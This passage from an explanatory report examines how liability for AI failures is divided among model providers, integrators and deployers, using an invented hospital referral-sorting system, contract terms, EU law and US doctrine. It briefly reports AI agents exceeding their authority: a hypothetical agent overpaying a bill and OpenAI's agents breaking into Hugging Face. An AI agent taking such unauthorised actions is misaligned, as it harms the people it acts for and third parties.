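The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, because comparing it only with the most recent one could allow a slow decline. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could lose five points without failing a test. The test data must stay separate from the training data. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, it must record the failure and not release the change. The guidance also includes a question about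 whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning to an earlier version, but it doesn't require them.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. A retrained version that meets these criteria can go straight into use. But if the manufacturer finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this, it has to apply again because the plan didn't cover prediction.

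Manufacturers have used such plans for real products. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The developers also checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

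But most manufacturers don't use the plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that a later study also found low use and called it a "missed opportunity". These figures don't show whether devices with plans are safer.

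The plans also assume that the manufacturer controls the changes. The hospital's integrator can't describe how the model provider will retrain its model or with what data. But the integrator can still use the rest of the method, whether or not a regulator requires it. Its plan could allow a new version of the general-purpose model if tests showed that the whole workflow would stay within the hospital's error budget. It could also rule out using the software for a new kind of letter until the hospital had rewritten its assurance case.

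## Assigning responsibility and writing it into contracts

A rollback rule or an error budget is useful only if someone is responsible for acting on it. In the invented hospital example, the model provider, the integrator and the hospital could each assume the responsibility belongs to one of the others. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance who holds each duty and writing it into their contracts.

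### Four grounds for giving someone a duty

The main reasons to give a party a duty are that it controls the risk, knows about the risk, benefits from the system, or can afford to pay for harm. At the hospital, these reasons apply to different organisations. The integrator controls most of the workflow. The hospital knows its patients and benefits from any staff time the software saves. The model provider is probably the richest of the three, but it may not know that anyone uses its model to sort referral letters.

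Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a supplier may keep a risk confidential or fail to notice it. Other risks, such as a mismatch between a search index and its query encoder, appear only when components work together. Suppliers can't disclose a risk that none of them has seen, so somebody has to test the combination.

Assigning different duties to different parties can resolve part of the conflict. Whoever has the control and knowledge needed to prevent harm should handle testing and repairs. It seems fair for those who gain from a system to compensate people harmed by its mistakes. But if only the hospital ever paid, the integrator would have little financial reason to fix the retriever. Whoever pays the patient therefore needs a way to recover the money from whoever could have prevented the harm.

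### Where the main burden should fall

In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) suggests four principles for regulators to consider: what information each party can provide (transparency), who has the best incentive to deal with a risk (incentivisation), who could deal with it most effectively (efficacy), and what contracts can settle (accountability).

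Who should find and fix faults depends on how a firm supplies its product. If a customer only sends requests to a model over a network, only the developer can change the model, so a regulator could give the developer most of the duty to find and fix the model's faults. A firm that has a system built under contract may be best placed to notice problems, while the contract obliges the developer to fix them. In the hospital's chain, which combines the two arrangements, the provider would fix the model, the integrator would fix the product, and the hospital would monitor the results.

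Brown's principles are a sensible checklist, but they don't determine which should take priority when they conflict. For example, the party best able to fix a fault might be a developer abroad, and Brown acknowledges that a British regulator might struggle to enforce a duty against it.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, want model suppliers to face more of the checks. Five years earlier, their proposals centred on the team that developed an application. They now think this is inadequate because many applications depend on a few general-purpose models, which suppliers revise without a published schedule and don't fully understand. They therefore rely more on supplier licences, model certificates, independent safety bodies and incident reports than on audits of the suppliers' customers. Other parties, including users who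 deliberately get around a model's safeguards, would still be responsible for their own contributions.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez illustrate this with a hypothetical government system that looks for security threats in public messages. Over time, the agency starts monitoring the whole population, analysts find prompts that reveal people's political views, and some users bypass the safeguards. They imagine the platform detecting the unusual traffic, the integrator spotting the change of purpose, and the model provider having already documented the risk of political inferences. The example is a good argument for checks at every level but a weaker one for concentrating on the model supplier, because the agency itself decided to monitor more people and certifying the model wouldn't have stopped it.

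The hospital's figures show a similar limit. If the general-purpose model never made a mistake when its inputs were right, the workflow would avoid about 280 of its 970 wrong urgency ratings a month. The rest start with the reader model or the retriever, although a better general-purpose model might recover from some of those errors. The case for checking suppliers is stronger across a whole industry, because one thorough test of a model can protect every organisation that uses it.

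A third view is that the deployer should be responsible because it chose how to use the software. The hospital chose to automate its sorting, and it could have limited the software to letters about minor problems such as sore knees. Holding it responsible would also encourage it to choose its suppliers carefully.

Reed and colleagues consider this argument by comparing an AI system to a machine or an appointed human agent. They point out that a person's legal responsibility for what an agent or machine does depends on what the person could foresee and what precautions they took. If the hospital tested the software carefully and the provider then changed the model without notice, the hospital didn't knowingly choose the new risk.

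They propose keeping the regulated organisation as the main responsible party, but giving its suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research and, as a supplier, would probably prefer the first part of the proposal to the second. The proposal fits the hospital case well because only the hospital can decide not to use the software, but it can't repair most of the components.

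### Responsibility gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, distinguishes four such gaps. First, there may be nobody it is fair to blame. Second, the people involved may be unable to understand or explain their part in what happened. Third, officials may be unable to explain a decision to the public. Fourth, people may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or may lack the motivation to carry it out.

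The usual reply is that someone always chose to deploy the system. This is a good answer to who should pay, since liability doesn't require blame, and it also identifies someone to blame if the choice was careless. But suppose the hospital's director had good evidence that the software was safe, and it then failed in a way nobody could have predicted. Blaming her would be unfair, and her decision to buy the software wouldn't help her explain to a patient why it marked his letter as routine.

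The reply is also weaker for agents. As Reed and colleagues explain, the user sets an agent's goal but the agent works out how to reach it, so the agent may take a harmful step the user never considered. The user still chose to give the agent that freedom, and could have restricted what it was able to do.

Many gaps have organisational causes that people can fix. The hospital could close much of the fourth gap by telling each person what she has to prevent and giving her time to do so.

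### How engineers see their own part

Interviews suggest this gap is common. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) asked 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects which harms they felt able and obliged to address. Participants readily accepted that their systems could do harm but usually thought preventing it was somebody else's job.

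Their answers varied with their place in the chain. One who worked far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes become gun barrels, and said "I didn't make the gun". An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing parts knew the translations could be biased. He expected the next engineer to know this too, and thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Further downstream, the technical lead at a virtual-reality company could see possible harms more clearly and wanted some control over who bought the product. But he was glad other staff dealt with customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

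Widder and Nafus trace these attitudes partly to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also lets engineers treat other people's components, and the effects of their own, as outside their job. The translation engineer described the division of labour as a plain fact and didn't seem to be making excuses.

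The sample was small, and all but one of the participants were men. The interviews recorded what people thought and did not measure whether their products did more harm. But an earlier study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found much the same thing. The developers it studied wanted to prevent harm but ultimately left the main responsibility with their users. One who worked on healthcare took the issue more personally because he felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. This suggests that contact with the people affected may help.

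*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly blame another. Regulators don't always accept this. For example, the US Federal Communications Commission fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden's voice, although the company was only one of several parties involved.

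*AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023) suggests that firms could state more clearly who has which ethical task, improve communication between the makers of different components, or find ways of working that don't depend on modular supply chains. The third would be a drastic change for the hospital, which can't build its own general-purpose model, but it can do the first with a table listing each task and who is responsible for it.

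### A responsibility table for the hospital

This table gives each duty in the invented example to one party. The details are also invented.

| Duty | Who holds it | What the others must do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the workflow before launch and after changes | Integrator's head of testing | The hospital supplies letters with agreed urgencies; the model provider gives 90 days' notice of changes |
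| Monitoring results | Hospital's clinical safety lead | The integrator supplies logs and nightly test results |
| Stopping the software | Hospital's clinical safety lead, or the duty manager at night | The integrator provides a stop button and restores the last good version |
| Notifying other organisations | Integrator's incident manager | The hospital and the model provider report faults to the integrator |
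| Notifying patients | Hospital's medical director | The integrator lists the affected letters |
| Compensating patients | Hospital | The integrator and the model provider repay losses that their faults caused |

If a duty is given to everyone, each party could wait for another to act. A single holder can still get help, but is accountable if nobody does the work. Naming a job title is better than naming only an organisation, because a message to "the integrator" might sit in a shared inbox all weekend.

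The integrator runs the tests because it controls most of the components, but it has a financial interest in their success. *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility for AI in safety-critical systems, discusses a proposal to assign conflicting responsibilities to different bodies. The hospital therefore checks the test results before launch and can stop the software without the integrator's agreement.

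The hospital pays patients first because patients know where they were treated and may never have heard of the other two companies. A patient with cancer shouldn't have to wait for payment while the three organisations argue about the retriever. But the arrangement is fair to the hospital only if it can recover the money afterwards, which depends largely on its contracts.

### Contract terms

A contract can divide the cost of harm to a patient between the parties, but it can't change what they owe the patient, who never signed it. The hospital has a contract with the integrator but probably none with the model provider, so the integrator has to get matching promises from the provider. If the provider gives only 30 days' notice of a change, the integrator can't safely promise the hospital 90.

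A **warranty** is a promise that a statement about the product is true. The hospital needs one that covers the whole workflow, such as a promise from the integrator that at most 10% of letters get the wrong urgency before any checks. The contract also has to specify how to measure the error rate. Suppose clinicians audit 300 letters a month and the true error rate is 9.7%. Chance alone would produce more than 30 errors in nearly two months out of five, so the integrator would often appear to have broken the warranty when it hadn't. If the contract instead required a remedy only at 40 or more errors, a false alarm would occur about once in 40 months. If the true error rate rose to 15%, the audit would still catch it in about four months out of five.

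An **indemnity** is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified events, such as a patient's claim over a software fault. A **liability cap** limits how much a supplier has to pay, often to the fees for a set period.

Liability caps can move most of a loss downstream. Suppose a hospital pays a patient €900,000 for a delayed diagnosis (all figures here are invented), and everyone agrees that the model provider's faulty update caused the delay. The hospital pays the integrator €60,000 a year, the integrator pays the provider €10,000 a year, and each contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. The hospital recovers €60,000 from the integrator, which recovers €10,000 from the provider. That leaves the hospital with €840,000 of the loss, the integrator with €50,000 and the provider with €10,000. The hospital could ask for a much higher cap for injuries to patients, but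 a €5 million cap would help little if the integrator couldn't pay that much.

**Audit rights** let a customer inspect a supplier's tests and records, or send an independent expert to inspect them, but they don't guarantee that problems are found. Brown describes a 2021 Brazilian police investigation into illegally mined gold that may have ended up in phones and games consoles despite the industry's codes of conduct and audits. An audit right is more useful if the contract specifies what happens after a bad result, such as a deadline for repairs.

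The contract should also require logs that show what each component received and produced, which version was running, and what the nurse changed. Brown cites research suggesting that saving a system's state at the time it causes harm is the most important step for accountability. The integrator can save its own components, but it would need the model provider to keep old versions available for testing. A delayed diagnosis might not be discovered for years, so keeping the logs for 90 days wouldn't be enough.

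Finally, an **incident notice** clause sets a deadline for reporting faults. These deadlines add up along a chain. If the provider has three days to tell the integrator, and the integrator has three more to tell the hospital, about 2,000 letters could pass through the faulty software before the hospital hears about the fault. With one day each, about 670 could.

The hospital and the integrator may not get all of these terms. Brown warns that upstream suppliers are often larger and more powerful than their customers, who may have little room to negotiate, as already happens to customers of cloud services. EU law can help because it requires a written agreement between some suppliers and limits how far firms can contract out of liability. A small integrator that has to accept standard terms can still choose a different supplier, add its own checks or sell a more limited product.

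### Who pays when a bank customer's AI agent makes a mistake

Banks offer a current example of standard terms that shift risk. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) reported that the three banks had warned customers about losses from AI agents' mistakes.

Under JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), last updated in March, the bank treats an agent's instructions as if the customer had given them personally, and has no duty to check whether the agent had permission. The customer must monitor the agent and is responsible if it misinterprets her instructions, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it". If she asked an agent to pay a €200 bill and it paid €2,000, she would bear the loss under the agreement.

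The agreement also supplies the bank's digital services "as is" and excludes liability for indirect losses. The exclusions apply only as far as the law allows, and they don't remove any legal duty the bank has to act in good faith and with reasonable care. A court might therefore not enforce every part of the agreement.

The customer chose to use the agent and can withdraw its access. But she probably can't predict its mistakes, whereas its developer could make them less likely and the bank could block an unusual payment. The developer isn't a party to the agreement, so her chances of recovering the money from the developer depend on another set of terms, which she may not have read either.

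JPMorgan also blocks outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes similar restrictions at those two banks. Citi still lets customers share read-only information with some outside services. Bank of America was limiting agents' access while it worked out who should be liable for payments that agents authorise. Blocking protects customers better than a liability clause does, but it also stops them from using agents that work well.

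### Insurance exclusions

Insurance could cover the €840,000 that the caps leave with the hospital, but some insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

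Other insurers sell cover for AI-related losses. In 2025, the company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI product performs worse than expected.

The hospital would need to check its medical malpractice policy, which is usually separate from general liability insurance. It should also ask for proof of the integrator's insurance, because an exclusion in that policy could make the integrator's indemnity almost worthless. An exclusion limited to generative AI could cause a dispute about which component was at fault. If the retriever found the wrong guideline and the general-purpose model followed it, the insurer might blame the model and the hospital might blame the retriever.

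Percy and d'Avila Garcez count insurers among the organisations that can hold AI firms to account. An insurer could, for example, lower the integrator's premium if the integrator tested every new version on the hospital's letters. An insurer whose policies exclude AI altogether has no reason to ask about those tests.

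## How EU law divides responsibility

A patient must rely on legislation to claim compensation from a company she has never dealt with. Two EU laws matter most here. The AI Act gives companies duties to meet before anything goes wrong, and regulators can fine those that don't. A new product liability directive sets out when people can claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software.

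### Roles under the AI Act

Under the Act, a company is a provider if it develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. This definition is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked. In the invented hospital example, the integrator counts as the provider of the referral software, the hospital as its deployer, and the model provider as the provider of a general-purpose model.

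Many of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use. Others are high-risk because they belong to a type of product, such as certain medical devices, that already needs an outside assessment under a law listed in Annex I. The hospital's software could fall into the second group, and the examples below assume that it does.

The integrator then has to document the software and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The hospital has lighter duties. It must follow the integrator's instructions, monitor the software, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the hospital has reason to think the software is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the integrator and the regulator. The hospital must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

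### When another firm becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or any other firm takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
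3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

A hospital could become the provider of a high-risk AI system without realising it. Suppose it pays for a chatbot to help staff write emails, and a manager then sets it up to sort referral letters. If that use is high-risk, the hospital becomes the provider and has to test and document a product that it didn't build and can't look inside.

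A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. A new edition of the guideline library wouldn't count if the integrator had planned for new editions in its assessment, but using the software to sort emergency patients probably would. A company that describes future changes early has less to do when it makes them, as with the change plans that the FDA approves for medical devices.

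### What suppliers have to share

When a new firm becomes the provider, the original one loses that role for that system but must help its successor. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires this help to include, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, a description of the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and access for testing.

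The original provider owes none of this, however, if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception seems fair to a company that sells an office chatbot and never wanted to support a medical product, but any such company can add this prohibition to its terms of use. The hospital in the chatbot example would then have all of a provider's duties and no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to fulfil them.

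The integrator is in a better position because it openly buys the general-purpose model as a component. Article 25 requires the integrator and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply with the Act. The amended text names AI models. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

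The Omnibus added fines for breaching the duty to cooperate or the duty to make a written agreement. A small integrator can cite these fines when a large model provider offers only its standard terms. But Article 25 doesn't set a notice period for model updates or determine who pays for harm, so the integrator would still have to negotiate with the provider for the 90 days' notice it promised the hospital.

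Article 53 of the AI Act entitles integrators to some information without having to negotiate for it. Providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation up to date and make it available to anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for integrators to meet their own duties, though providers can protect their trade secrets. Open-source models are exempt unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk.

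This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute told Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). The integrator might learn from the documentation that the model handles abbreviations badly, but would still need to test it on the hospital's own letters.

### The postponed dates

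The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 25, don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later, shortly before the original deadline.

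Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and companies can keep selling new copies of them. If a system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. An integrator could launch its software in July 2028 and avoid the high-risk duties for some time, as long as it did not change the design significantly. That would be hard if the software were built on an AI model and the model's provider replaced it every year.

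### Software as a product

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market, or first put into use, from 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for certain kinds of harm caused by a defective product, even if nobody was careless. The definition of a product now expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's own computer or in the cloud.

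Information doesn't count as a product under the directive. The text of a guideline in the hospital's library is probably information, so a patient harmed by a wrong waiting time in that text might have no claim. She might have one if the retriever picked the wrong guideline, because the fault would then lie in software, which does count as a product.

The 1985 rules still apply to software marketed before 9 December, though it was often unclear whether they covered software. But a substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out. If product safety law sets a test for substantial modification, that test applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must also create, change or increase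 a hazard. A software update can meet this test, so replacing the general-purpose model in a 2025 referral product in 2027 might bring that product under the new directive.

EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and Austria, at least, seems certain to be late. Its justice ministry published a draft only on 23 October. Consultation ended on 12 November, but the government had still not submitted a bill when Wolf Theiss updated its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* described slow progress in many countries and growing differences between national versions. Covington (2025) and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* track progress across the EU.

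If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. She has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### What an injured patient has to show

Suppose the hospital's software marks a letter about a suspected tumour as routine. The patient sees a specialist six weeks late, and by then the cancer has spread. Under the directive, she has to prove that she suffered harm, that the software was defective, and that the defect caused the harm. The harm can be a physical or medically recognised psychological injury, but the wait alone isn't enough. The integrator could argue that the cancer would have spread anyway.

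A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive sets no accuracy threshold, so courts will have to decide how this applies to software that everybody expects to make some mistakes. A single wrong urgency rating probably won't prove a defect. But the integrator can't defend itself just by showing that it disclosed an error rate, because a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. The patient's best evidence would be a pattern of errors, such as logs showing 40 suspected cancers marked as routine in a month when the hospital had set a limit of 10.

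The companies hold most of that evidence. Once the patient has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the company she is suing must disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can restrict access to trade secrets and require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

These rules don't cover firms that she hasn't sued, which is a reason to sue both the integrator and the model provider. They also can't recover logs that no longer exist. She has three years to sue from when she learns, or should have learned, of the harm, the defect and the responsible company. Her right normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A hospital that kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months could have deleted them long before she sued.

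Several presumptions make her task easier, although the company can try to rebut each of them. The court must presume that the software was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence
- the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use

If the software was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. A late cancer diagnosis is a typical result of software that marks urgent letters as routine, so this presumption could help her a great deal.

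Another presumption suits AI especially well. If the claimant would find it excessively difficult, even with the disclosed evidence, to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused her harm, she only has to show that this is likely. The directive's preamble mentions machine learning as a technology that can make a case complex enough to qualify, and she wouldn't have to explain how the model works to show that she faced this difficulty.

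The delay to the AI Act weakens one of these presumptions. Once the high-risk duties apply, a patient could argue that the software was defective because it did not meet them, for instance if it kept no logs or gave the nurse no effective means of oversight under Article 14. Until August 2028, the patient would have to rely on another safety rule, such as one for medical devices.

### The integrator and the model provider

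The patient has an easier case against the integrator. As the manufacturer of the finished product, the integrator is liable for a defect in any component that it built in or allowed another firm to supply, including later updates. She therefore doesn't have to find out whether the reader model, the retriever or the general-purpose model failed. This removes much of the many hands problem for her, although the companies still have to settle among themselves who was responsible.

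To claim from the model provider, she has to show that the general-purpose model was defective and made the referral software defective. If the provider is outside the EU, she can claim from its importer or authorised representative instead. The provider has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the design of the integrator's product or from instructions the integrator gave it. For example, if the reader model left out a symptom, the model provider could reasonably blame the integrator's decision not to pass on the original letter.

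A harder case is the earlier example of an update that improves a model in general but worsens the hospital's results. The model provider could argue that it had supplied a better model and that the integrator should have tested it. The integrator couldn't use that argument against the patient, because her claim depends on whether the finished product was safe.

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they marketed the product, but not if it came from software or updates within their control. They can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though countries can remove this defence for some products. This defence would rarely work for an ordinary misclassified letter, since language models are well known to make such mistakes.

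Neither company can use a contract or a licence disclaimer to limit what it owes the patient, and national law can't cap the amount. For physical injuries, these rules largely remove the barrier that Nissenbaum called ownership without liability.

### Why the hospital's liability is different

The hospital is normally a service provider, not a manufacturer, and the directive doesn't cover services as such. The patient's claim against it therefore usually depends on national contract or negligence law, which differs between countries and which the directive leaves in place. She might have to show that the hospital was careless, perhaps because it gave the nurse 40 seconds per letter or ignored an alarm.

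However, a hospital could become a manufacturer if it developed the software for its own use, put its own name on the integrator's product, or substantially modified that product outside the integrator's control and then put it into service. Public funding wouldn't necessarily exempt it. A hospital that trained its own urgency model to save money might therefore take on liability that it could have left with a supplier.

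Even if the nurse approved the booking by mistake, that doesn't reduce what the integrator owes the patient. If a defective product and a third party's act or omission together cause the harm, the manufacturer remains liable for the full amount. Only a fault by the patient, or by someone she is responsible for, can reduce that liability. This makes it harder for the integrator to use the nurse as a moral crumple zone in court, although it could still seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

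### Who can recover from whom

If the integrator and the model provider are both liable, the patient can recover the full sum from either. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. It protects her if one of them is bankrupt or hard to find. The company that pays can then claim money back from the other under national law.

The earlier example of liability caps, in which the model provider's faulty update led to €900,000 in compensation, shows how much her choice could matter. Suppose that the update made the model defective and that national courts enforce the caps between companies. The invented loss would then fall as follows:

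| Whom the patient claims from | Hospital bears | Integrator bears | Model provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, under national law | €840,000 | €50,000 | €10,000 |
| Integrator | €0 | €890,000 | €10,000 |
| Model provider | €0 | €0 | €900,000 |

The model provider could owe €10,000 or €900,000 for the same mistake, depending on whom the patient sues. She would probably start with the hospital, because she knows it, or the integrator, because she would have less to prove. The integrator therefore has more reason than before to negotiate a higher cap or buy insurance.

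A hospital that compensates an injured patient first may have another way to recover its money. The directive allows someone who has taken over the patient's rights, by law or by contract, to claim in her place. If national law gave those rights to the hospital, it could claim directly from the model provider. The hospital has no contract with the provider, so no contractual cap would limit the claim.

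Under the directive, an integrator can make a binding agreement never to claim money back from a small software supplier, such as a ten-person start-up that sold it the retriever. The supplier has to qualify as a small enterprise when it markets the component, counting any companies linked to it, so a small subsidiary of a large group wouldn't qualify. The patient could still sue the supplier despite the waiver.

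### Losses that the directive doesn't cover

If an AI agent deletes an accounting firm's client records and restoring them costs €50,000, the firm can't claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. The firm would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, which may cap liability. If the same agent deleted someone's family photos, the owner could claim the cost of restoring them. A self-employed photographer who used the same camera and files for family and client work could claim for damage to the camera, but not for loss of the files.

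The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, even for consumers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's terms, which make customers bear the losses from their AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses the customer's money. The customer whose agent paid €2,000 instead of €200 would get no help from the new rules.

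### The dispute over new liability rules

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring fault-based claims in national courts. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output, among other measures. It would have covered deployers as well as developers, so it might have helped the patient bring a claim against the hospital. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc explains in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

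The argument resumed in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

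Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, said that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also said that the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, Jahangir reports. But Axel Voss, another centre-right MEP, from Germany, has criticised how the Commission enforces the Act and has joined the discussion of gaps in the law.

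The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, but the EU's new product liability rules already treat software that injures someone much like a faulty phone charger. Those rules still leave some narrow gaps. Manufacturers can escape liability if they prove that they never marketed a product or put it into service, which could exclude harm during testing. Businesses such as Hugging Face can't claim under them at all, and people harmed by a careless deployer still depend on national law.

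A short law aimed at those gaps would be easier to justify than a general law on AI liability. Opponents have a reasonable case for waiting on the rest, because no court has yet applied the new presumptions and nobody knows how much they will help. Waiting would do the least harm to people with physical injuries, which the directive covers, and the most to companies harmed by somebody else's AI agent.

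## How courts and US law divide responsibility

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's product liability directive. State courts built most of the rules on defective products case by case, and judges are now applying them to AI, along with older laws on negligence and discrimination. Few of these cases have reached a final judgment, so the stage each has reached matters.

### The component parts doctrine

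In 1996 a metal press crushed McArthur Davis's hand at a microwave-oven factory in Memphis. Davis was reaching in to remove scrap when a colleague restarted the production line. Komatsu, which made the press, had fitted it with a light curtain, which stops the press when something interrupts the beam. But another company, Orii, had laid out the line to the factory's specifications, with a robot where it would have kept interrupting the beam, so the line could run only with the curtain switched off.

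Davis settled with Orii but continued his case against Komatsu. A federal appeals court then asked Tennessee's highest court whether state law protected suppliers in Komatsu's position. In the Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), the judges adopted the component parts doctrine, as every other court that had faced the question had done. Under this doctrine, a supplier is liable for harm from a finished product in only two situations:

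1. The component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Without this limit, a supplier would need experts in every customer's business to check designs it had no role in. A supplier participates substantially if, for example, it designs a component specially for the product, helps to change the product so that the component fits, or plays a large role in choosing the component. Building a component to the buyer's specifications doesn't count, and neither does giving technical advice on its own.

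### Applying the doctrine to a general-purpose model

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), a standard instruction for juries, requires the injured person to prove one of the two exceptions. It also quotes a ruling that suppliers of versatile materials such as chains, valves and gravel can't be expected to become experts in everything their customers might make.

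A general-purpose model looks like a versatile material. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that its developers need not know how other firms will adapt it or for what purpose, and that there is no single task to test it on. By this reasoning, the invented hospital's model provider would owe the patient nothing unless the model itself was defective.

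But a model provider, unlike a gravel supplier, keeps running its product and can change it after the integrator has tested it. California's version of the doctrine also covers components that a manufacturer changes or transforms while making the finished product. An integrator that only sends requests over a network doesn't change the model, so a provider might not qualify for the protection. California courts also consider whether the maker of the finished product could have discovered the hazard. The integrator could find many of the model's weaknesses by testing it on the hospital's letters, but not those that appear only after an unannounced update.

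It is also hard to say when a model is itself defective. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) sets out the three kinds of defect in US law: manufacturing defects, which are departures from the normal production process; design defects, which are features that create more risk than benefit; and inadequate instructions or warnings. A 3% error rate doesn't fit any of these easily. The fault that sent some of Anthropic's customers' requests to the wrong servers in 2025 looks more like a manufacturing defect, because those customers didn't get the service Anthropic meant to provide. If a provider knew its model misread medical abbreviations and told nobody, that could be a failure to warn. US courts also haven't settled when software counts as a product.

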